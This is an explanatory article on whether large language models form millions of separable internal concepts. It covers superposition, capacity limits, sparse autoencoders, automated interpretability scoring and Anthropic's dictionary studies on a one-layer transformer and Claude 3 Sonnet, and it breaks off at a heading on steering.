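# Learned concepts in large AI models: the evidence that millions can be separated without supervision

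## What the claim says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights using a great deal of text or images. As a result, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. For example, a language model can answer questions about bridges or tax law even though nobody programmed in a definition of a bridge.

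Many researchers hold that neural networks form distinct internal concepts, that large ones form millions, and that a suitable tool can separate them without being told what to look for. A concept here means something a person could name, such as a bridge, sarcasm or a coding error. The idea grew out of chance finds. In 2012, a Google network trained on unlabelled video frames had one unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit that tracked sentiment in a model trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar discoveries from 2015 and 2016, when researchers examined an older kind of language network by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation.

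### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to every token's list, partly from the lists of other tokens, and adds it to that list. After layer ℓ, each token's list equals its starting list plus everything layers 1 to ℓ have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

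An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one token or one image. The layer's width, or dimension, is how many numbers the list contains. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists residual-stream widths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. Geometrically, an activation of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes.

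A neuron is one entry in a hidden list inside a layer. A block in each layer expands the original list into this longer one, applies a simple function to each entry separately, and compresses the result. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the function acts on each entry separately, the neurons' axes have a special status, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating its whole space and rotating the weights to match would not change what the model computes.

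### Concepts as directions

A concept may line up with a direction in activation space rather than with a single number. A direction is a fixed arrow, the same for every text, and an activation contains more of that arrow when the concept is more strongly present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the standard example from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The result is only approximate. When Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried the same arithmetic on a language model's token vectors, "queen" was among the forty nearest tokens but was not the nearest.

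The linear representation hypothesis generalises the illustration. An activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is that concept's strength on the token at hand, usually zero. To measure a concept, one takes the dot product of h with a chosen direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Researchers call a direction that the network itself uses for one concept a feature. The hypothesis does not make sarcasm easy to detect. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the route from text to the strengths α is almost certainly nonlinear, and only the last step, from strengths to activation, is a plain sum.

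Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier writers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept directions, each scaled by the concept's strength. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with the activation recovers each strength to within a small error. A network could satisfy the first claim but not the second if the concepts overlapped too much for dot products to recover their strengths accurately.

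Barez and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. Much evidence supports the weak version. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts from a model's activations, and adding a direction to an activation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have also found concepts that do not fit a single direction, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

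### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model of that width represents a million concepts as separate directions, some of those directions must overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has numbers to hold them, using a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then recover all 20 with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it kept more than 5, at first by giving two features exactly opposite directions and, as features became rarer,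 through more elaborate arrangements. Rarity matters because overlap does the most harm when several features are active together, which seldom happens with rare features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

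Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things (a monosemantic neuron responds to one). If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along two perpendicular neuron axes. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and so don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance from a network's initialisation, even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and in late 2026 some researchers argued that the field had misdiagnosed it.

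### Room to store and room to use

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, or the dot product of their unit vectors. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018), the chance that a random pair has a cosine of ε or more in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2).

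If ε is 1/8, the chance that a given pair fails is at most 2e⁻³², or about 1 in 40 trillion. N directions make about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of failing pairs is at most N²·e⁻³², which stays below one until N reaches e¹⁶, or 8.9 million. In general, N can grow to about exp(d·ε²/4). At 8.9 million, Gorban and Tyukin's result guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance that every pair passes. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance, N has to fall to about 0.9 million. The directions can be chosen at random.

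Tightening the tolerance ε from 1/8 to 1/10 cuts the formula's result from 8.9 million to 28,000. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, though, and Guha found that optimised sets of vectors pack far more tightly than the standard estimate of this type suggests. Guha also tried to measure the tolerance in real models from the overlaps between their token vectors. Among dozens of open models, one group, generally the wider ones, had values below 0.1, and another had values above 0.2. Applying these values to a model's concepts assumes that the concepts keep to the same tolerance as its token vectors.

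Reading the concepts back is harder than fitting them in. Suppose k of the stored directions are active at once, each with strength 1. The reading for an absent concept should be zero, but each active direction adds a stray amount of about 1/√d with a random sign, where d is the number of dimensions. Together these amounts produce interference of order √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this result and shows that for random directions the stray readings follow a bell curve. With 300 directions active in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is √(300/4096), or about 0.27, against a true signal of 1.

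That may sound tolerable until one remembers how many absent concepts there are. Take 8.9 million stored directions and count a concept as present whenever its reading passes 0.5:

| Concepts active at once | Typical interference | Absent concepts that pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | almost certainly none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 6,000 |
| 300 | 0.27 | about 290,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 1.4 million |

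When 300 concepts are actually present, there are nearly a thousand false alarms for each one. So a model that can store many concepts can't necessarily use many at once.

Garg and colleagues prove a version of this that does not depend on random directions. They require a reading to be accurate for every possible combination of k active concepts, including those in which all the overlaps push the reading the same way. Interference can then reach k times the largest overlap, so to keep it under a tolerance δ, the overlaps must stay below δ/k. Substituting δ/k for ε in the storage formula gives a width d of about 4k²·ln N/δ². The width needed grows with the square of the number of concepts active at once but only with the logarithm of the number stored. They also prove that no choice of directions can avoid this quadratic growth, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding a threshold to each reading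 does not help much either.

A decoder that can search for the smallest set of concepts that accounts for the activation needs much less width, proportional to k up to a logarithmic factor. But a transformer's next layer starts from weighted sums and does not run such a search, so the steeper requirement applies to what the model itself can use in a single step.

The arithmetic is less restrictive for real networks, for two reasons. Training can give well-separated directions to concepts that often occur together and let concepts that rarely occur together share directions. Readings also need to be accurate only on typical text, not for every possible combination of concepts. But computing with concepts takes more neurons than representing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, such as taking the logical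 "and" of pairs of features, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons that is one to two million, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify.

### Two meanings of "without supervision"

In machine learning, supervision means labelled examples, such as a thousand pictures marked "cat" and a thousand marked "not cat". The claim about learned concepts is that supervision is absent at two separate points, which are easy to confuse.

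"Without supervision" can describe how the model itself was trained. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Chat models are trained further on people's judgements of their replies, but those judgements don't name concepts inside the network. Many image classifiers learn from pictures with category labels, but nobody labels the curves, textures or snouts that their intermediate layers come to detect.

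The other is the tool that separates the concepts. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, finds only what its maker thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from unlabelled activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues describe the first approach as finding network components for given roles, and the second as finding the roles of given components. Working without labels appeals to people worried that a model has learned something nobody expected.

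Researchers still choose the sample of text and the number of entries before the tool produces its dictionary. Afterward, a person or another AI model looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a name for it. The name is a guess, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature even if a description fits it well.

### The five parts of the claim

The claim runs several assertions together, and a study can support one of them while leaving another untouched.

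1. The concepts exist in the model. The directions belong to the network and play a part in what it computes; the tool did not make them up. Shi and colleagues grade evidence on this point. That a classifier can read a concept from an activation counts for little. It counts for more if changing the direction changes the model's behaviour as the concept would predict.

2. A tool can separate them. Without labels, it returns the concepts one at a time, so that one dictionary entry answers to one concept. It would fail here if it scattered one concept over many entries or lumped several into one.

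3. They number in the millions. The capacity arithmetic shows that the space permits this and no more. Guha takes the millions of entries that researchers extracted from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose width is far smaller, as direct evidence of superposition. The inference holds only if the entries match features of the model, and researchers decide for themselves how many entries a dictionary has. Barez and colleagues add that such tools can return interpretable entries even where there is no superposition.

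4. Larger and better-trained models separate more of them. This is a comparison between models, so it needs the same method on both sides. A larger dictionary or a longer search could otherwise produce the difference on its own.

5. All this holds for flagship models, the most capable ones a developer has at the time, and not only for small research models. Outsiders have the least to go on here. Luisto's table of widths has no figure for GPT-4, the first Claude models or Gemini Ultra, because their developers have not disclosed one, and without the width nobody outside can work even the capacity arithmetic for them.

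## A one-layer transformer and how a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers can try to prevent this during training or undo it afterwards. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first tried to prevent it by training small models in which very few neurons fired at a time, in some cases only one. This got rid of superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

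*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why training can favour a neuron that fires in more than one context, using a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The text has four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty and otherwise gives equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

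The team therefore left the model unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder to decompose its activations. Other researchers were working on the same idea, and Bricken and colleagues credit interim reports by Lee Sharkey and others with singling out sparse autoencoders.

### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

A sparse autoencoder receives an activation x, a list of d numbers, and is meant to output a copy of it. In between, it turns x into a list of m numbers, one for each dictionary entry, and m is usually larger than d. In Anthropic's version, the whole process takes four steps.

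1. Subtract a learned offset, b_d, from x.
2. For each entry, take the dot product of the result with that entry's own list of weights and add a learned bias. This is the encoder.
3. Apply a ReLU. The result is the entry's activation, f. An entry fires when its f is above zero.
4. Multiply each entry's f by that entry's direction, an arrow of length 1 in activation space, add up the results and put the offset back. This is the decoder, and its directions are the dictionary.

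In symbols:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e holds the encoder weights, W_d holds the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A negative bias in b_e acts as a threshold that keeps small overlaps with other concepts' directions from making an entry fire.

Training adjusts all these values to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large sample of activations:

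L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the entry activations, multiplied by a weight λ that researchers choose. Without the penalty, the network could copy x by using many entries, and none of them would need to mean anything. With it, the solutions with the lowest loss use few entries. The directions must have length 1 because the network could otherwise double a direction and halve its f, which would halve that entry's penalty without changing the output.

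The penalty also makes every reading slightly too low. Suppose one entry should fire at strength 1 and λ is 0.1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest when the reading f is 0.95. Later designs such as TopK drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

An activation of 512 numbers can determine the unknown strengths of 4,096 features only if nearly all of those strengths are zero. Anthropic's team tried several methods that are stronger than a sparse autoencoder at finding such solutions. One reason they gave for choosing the autoencoder was that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The autoencoder's encoder has much the same form as a layer of the model, so it should be about as powerful.

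Researchers judge the result by several numbers. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction of the activations scores 1, and one no better than the average activation scores 0. The number of dictionary entries that fire on each token is often written L0. Dead entries never fire on a large sample of text, so a dictionary's effective size can be much smaller than its nominal size.

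Raising λ lowers both the number of active entries and the explained variance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and explained variance, with no bend in the curve to suggest a best value of λ. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

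### When one entry is cheaper than two

The loss measures only how accurately the autoencoder copies its input and how large the sum of the hidden layer's entries is. That sum is not always smallest when each concept has exactly one entry.

The three concepts in the earlier example, A, B and C, have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A text that contains both A and B has the activation (0.5, 0.87), the sum of their directions. A dictionary with separate entries for A and B can copy it exactly by firing both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the sum also has length 1, so a dictionary with a single entry in that direction can copy the activation just as well by firing that entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ.

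The encoder can learn either arrangement. With weights (1, 0.58) and no bias, an entry is 1 on A, 0 on B and 1 on the two together. With weights (1, 1.73) and a bias of −1, an entry is 0 on A alone, 0 on B alone and 1 on the two together.

If the dictionary has room for only three entries, a merged entry takes the place of C:

| Text contains | Activation | Loss with entries for A, B, C | Loss with entries for A, B, A+B |
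|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 0) | λ | λ |
| B alone | (−0.5, 0.87) | λ | λ |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 2λ | λ |
| C alone | (−0.5, −0.87) | λ | 1 |

The table ignores the slight shrinkage of readings. With λ at 0.1, the merged entry lowers the loss by 0.1 on every text that contains the pair and raises it by 0.9 on every text that contains C. The merged entry therefore gives a lower total loss once the pair is more than about nine times as common as C. The autoencoder then has an entry for a combination and none for C, a real concept. Till (2024) made this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* and added that a larger dictionary may not help, because the autoencoder can spend the extra entries on further combinations of common concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three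 colours and three shapes. Six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine entries such as "blue square" need only one active at a time.

In March 2024, researchers tested the idea on a toy network with two dimensions and four known features, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each sample combined one feature from each of two sets. The autoencoders mostly learned the combinations, and changing λ and the learning rate over two orders of magnitude did not reliably prevent this. Combinations still appeared when three-quarters of the samples contained a single feature. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is contrived, and that if two features always occur together, the pair is arguably the more natural unit. Choosing the number of active entries directly does not remove the problem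 either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders mix correlated features when that number is too low or too high, and that it was too low in most autoencoders in use.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that their dictionaries contained many features for a common word in one kind of text, such as "the" in physics writing. They acknowledged that the sparsity penalty might be producing these features, but suspected that some were real. A model with separate features for "the" and for physics can only add their effects on the next token, whereas a single feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction.

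### The 2023 experiment

For the main experiment, Anthropic's team trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Its residual stream had 128 dimensions and its hidden layer had 512 neurons. Such a model takes little compute to train and probably has fewer features to find than a larger one. Its output also depends almost linearly on its neurons, which makes the effect of each entry easy to calculate. This linearity made features more likely to turn out to be directions, and Bricken and colleagues warned that the results were therefore less likely to carry over to deeper models.

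The team recorded the outputs of the 512 neurons on about 8 billion tokens and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 entries. They judged that more data made the entries sharper. Some entries stopped firing during training, so the team restarted them at four points, using activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 entries, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and were unusual in other ways, so the team excluded both groups.

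To see how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the team replaced the neurons' outputs with the autoencoder's copy and measured the model's loss. The copy preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the copy from a dictionary of 131,072 entries preserved 94.5 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success because they are relative to a model with its hidden layer removed. The team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller hidden layer could reach similar percentages.

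### Rating the entries

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the study, rated entries and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he guessed its meaning and gave points for his confidence in the guess, how well strongly activating tokens fitted it, how well the effects on the next token fitted it, and how specific it was. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

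The team divided each entry's and neuron's range into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from all of them, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one at the top of its range. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 entries and neurons. The median score was 12 for the entry intervals and 0 for the neurons, which means that for a typical neuron he could not form a guess. The gap is large, but it comes from a small sample and a single rater with a stake in the result. The result also helped to settle the field's low opinion of neurons, though researchers reopened the question in 2026.

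Claude then ran a similar test on a larger scale. It wrote an explanation of each entry or neuron from sample texts, then used the explanation to predict activations on new texts. Its predictions were clearly more accurate for entries than for neurons. Claude also used the explanation alone to judge which tokens an entry or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for entries and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

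### Arabic script and DNA

The team examined a few entries much more closely, choosing ones whose meaning a simple program could check. One fired on Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this entry fired. The share of Arabic script among those tokens was 25 per cent where the entry was barely active and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. The entry missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different entry fired instead.

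An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so testing how the entry affects the output is an independent check. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens when the team set the entry to zero. They also gave the model a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 and fixed the entry at its highest observed value, and the generated text matched the entry's label.

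No single neuron matched the entry. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained a separate dictionary for it. That dictionary also had an Arabic entry, and the two entries' activations correlated at 0.91.

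Another entry fired on DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The team wrote a program to detect DNA, and its yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the entry. In the examples the team examined where the two disagreed, the program was usually wrong. For instance, it missed sequences that contained a space, while the entry fired on them. The model trained from a different starting point also had a matching DNA entry.

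Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that these were the easy cases. The dictionary also had an entry for text about fantasy games, which would be hard to write a program to recognise. For typical entries, the evidence of a match between the two transformers is weaker but still considerable. The median correlation between an entry and its closest counterpart in the other transformer's dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some entries split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries.

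Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the entries were interpretable. But more than half of all the entries fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what their shared direction meant.

### Small open models

Cunningham and colleagues published their study in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers, so their results partly addressed the worry about studying only a one-layer model. Their autoencoder used the same weights to read an entry as to write it. A training run on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

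They compared the entries with other directions, including random ones and those found by principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and independent component analysis (which looks for directions whose readings depart furthest from a bell curve). By the automated score, the entries were far more interpretable in the early layers, but this advantage shrank deeper in the model. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the entries were hardly better than the alternatives.

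Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether dictionary entries affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They needed to alter fewer dictionary entries than principal components to change the answer to another name. One entry fired on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the token "s" less likely to come next.

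However, the autoencoder's copies lost a serious amount of information. Replacing one layer's residual stream in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40. The method also had trouble with the neurons inside the layers, where a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons might have fewer than half of its entries active enough to score.

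### The automated interpretability score

To rate thousands of entries without reading them all, both studies adapted a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had introduced at OpenAI that May in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model reads texts with a neuron's activations marked on each token and writes a short explanation. A model then predicts the activations on other texts from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the explanation didn't help predict the activations. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and found more than 1,000 explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

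In Cunningham and colleagues' version, GPT-4 wrote the explanation from five fragments of text where the entry fired strongly. GPT-3.5 then predicted the entry's activations on ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The first five entries in one of their dictionaries, in no particular order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 explained the third as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

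This test mostly measures how well an explanation describes strong activations. Most entries are inactive on most random text, so an explanation can score well by distinguishing strong activations from none, without accounting for the weaker activations in between, where an entry may be responding to something else. The test can also miss an explanation that is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "2000 and 2001". The five strong texts all contain "2000". If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

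Huang and colleagues then checked 300 of OpenAI's neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences that fitted each explanation and collected others on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the sentences written to fit the explanations, and the explanations fitted 50 per cent of the sentences on which the neurons fired. Among these 300, the original score barely predicted which explanations would do well.

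Researchers have tried to fix the test by changing which texts it uses. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, scores fell sharply, though the dictionary entries still beat the alternatives. Bricken and colleagues drew texts from the whole range of activation, but when they reweighted the results to reflect how rarely entries fire, many entries' scores dropped close to zero. They also trained a dictionary on a transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled, and its entries had a higher median automated score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's entries fired on only one particular token, which made them very easy to describe. Jermyn rated the real model's entries higher, partly because he also considered the entries' effects on the output.

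Later studies have met the same difficulty. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations written from an entry's strongest examples are concise but miss the rest of its range, and that testing only on strong examples hides this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes eight entries that scored above 0.9 but did not respond to new passages written to activate them, although the way the passages began may explain three of these failures. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in automated scores. Scores from studies that used different procedures are therefore hard to compare.

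### Doubts about larger models

In late 2023 it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. Bricken and colleagues were hopeful, citing Cunningham and colleagues' results and early results of their own. But the advantage of dictionary entries had faded in the later layers of Pythia, and OpenAI had found that its explanations of neurons worked poorly on larger models.

Bricken and colleagues also considered the compute needed for a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. The dictionary would have a million entries, each with 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, or 20 billion values for a single layer. Because many of the features would be rare, the autoencoder might also need to train on a large share of the model's training text. They thought it plausible that training the autoencoder would take more compute than training the model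 itself.

The researchers also did not know how many dictionary entries would be enough. They had tried up to 256 entries for every neuron in a one-layer model, and the larger dictionaries still contained new and rarer entries. They could not say whether a bigger model would need the same ratio or a much higher one.

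## Claude 3 Sonnet: a dictionary of 34 million entries

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company had released in March. They worked with the same version that customers used, which had already been trained as an assistant. Sonnet was the middle-sized Claude 3 model, and the flagship, Claude 3 Opus, was larger. The study first appeared on Anthropic's website, and the team posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

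### Three dictionaries

The team recorded the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream holds fewer numbers than a hidden layer, so the autoencoder needs less compute. It is also a running total of the earlier layers' outputs, so a feature that several of those layers build up together should appear there in one piece. The team chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold the most abstract concepts.

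The autoencoder had the same basic design as in the one-layer study, except that the directions could have any length. The team multiplied each entry's penalty by the length of its direction, which closes the same loophole as fixing the length at 1. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary text similar to what Sonnet had learned from, with no chat transcripts or images.

Training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. The team trained many small autoencoders to find the combination that reached a given loss with the least compute. The loss fell steadily as compute grew, and the best number of entries rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this trend to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. They treated the loss as a rough measure of quality. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable entries, but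 the team had little confidence that the loss was the best quantity to minimise.

| Entries | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

About 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million entries are alive. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones. The team counted an entry as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. An entry that fires on average once every 10 million tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of never firing in that sample, so some of the entries counted as dead may be rare ones.

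In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 entries fired on each token, and the copy of Sonnet's activations built from them explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Up to 35 per cent of the variance is therefore unexplained, and the entries' labels do not describe it.

Anthropic does not disclose Sonnet's width. If it matched GPT-3's, the largest dictionary would have about 2,700 entries per dimension, about 950 of them alive.

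### The Golden Gate Bridge entry

Templeton and colleagues began with four entries that were easy to describe. Two came from the largest dictionary, for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences. Two came from the smallest, for popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure such as tunnels, ferries and train lines. Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 examples of each entry firing and rated how well the text matched the description, from 0 for unrelated text to 3 for a clean match.

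The strongest activations all got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The bridge entry fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. Weak activations of the transport entry included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The team suggested that Sonnet might use weak activations to represent low confidence or a loosely related idea. They also suggested that the autoencoder might have separated the concepts imperfectly, that overlapping directions might be interfering with each other, or that the description might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows in weak activations.

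The team was not very worried about this, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and rounding the weakest ones down to zero barely harms the reconstruction. That is a fair reply if the aim is to tell when Sonnet is clearly dealing with the bridge. It is weaker evidence that one entry corresponds to one concept, since the label fits only the upper part of the entry's range. The four entries were also not a typical sample, because the team picked them for their simple descriptions.

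The bridge entry fired in other languages as well. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every case the bridge entry had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had never trained on activations from images. Some entries fire on almost any picture, so the team removed those that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge entry was the strongest on a picture of the bridge, followed by two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco. This is good evidence that the entry tracks something in Sonnet and not a quirk of the English training text.

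Even so, a mention of the bridge activates several related entries. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest were the entry for the bridge itself and entries for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks.

The rating test measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the entry fires. Templeton and colleagues did not rigorously measure sensitivity, which is whether the entry fires whenever the concept is present. They found it hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and an entry might stand for something narrower than its label. The Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check on one entry.

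A later method avoids the need for a label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a language model read 15 texts on which an entry fired and wrote ten similar ones. The researchers measured the entry's sensitivity as the share of new texts that made it fire. They tested a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most entries did well, but of 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. People compared 62 of the texts that had failed with the original examples and judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, compared with 83 per cent for real examples. Poor new texts therefore probably did not cause the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 entries to a million. If the same trend held for Sonnet, the largest dictionary would miss more instances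 of its concepts than the two smaller ones. The researchers could only test entries that fired fairly often and still fired on shortened texts, which excluded 79 per cent of the entries in dictionaries of a million.

### Entries for bugs and for addition

A dictionary could do well on bridges just by learning lists of words. To look for more than word lists, the team turned to computer code, where correctness can be defined exactly.

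One entry in the smallest dictionary fired on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language with very different syntax, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions. It also fired on division by zero, functions called with invalid input, writing to a null pointer and provably false statements such as 1 == 2. The team concluded that the entry represents a broad variety of errors in code, but did not establish that it covers all of them. They suspected that many entries represent different kinds of error.

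Another entry fired on the names of functions that add numbers. In one test, the function "bar" only called another function, "foo". The entry fired on "bar" when "foo" added its two inputs, but not when "bar" called a function that multiplied. The text around "bar" was almost the same in both versions, so the entry can't be responding to the name or to nearby words alone.

The team also forced the addition entry to five times its maximum while Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally gives the correct answer, 2, but with the entry forced up it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

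### Steering

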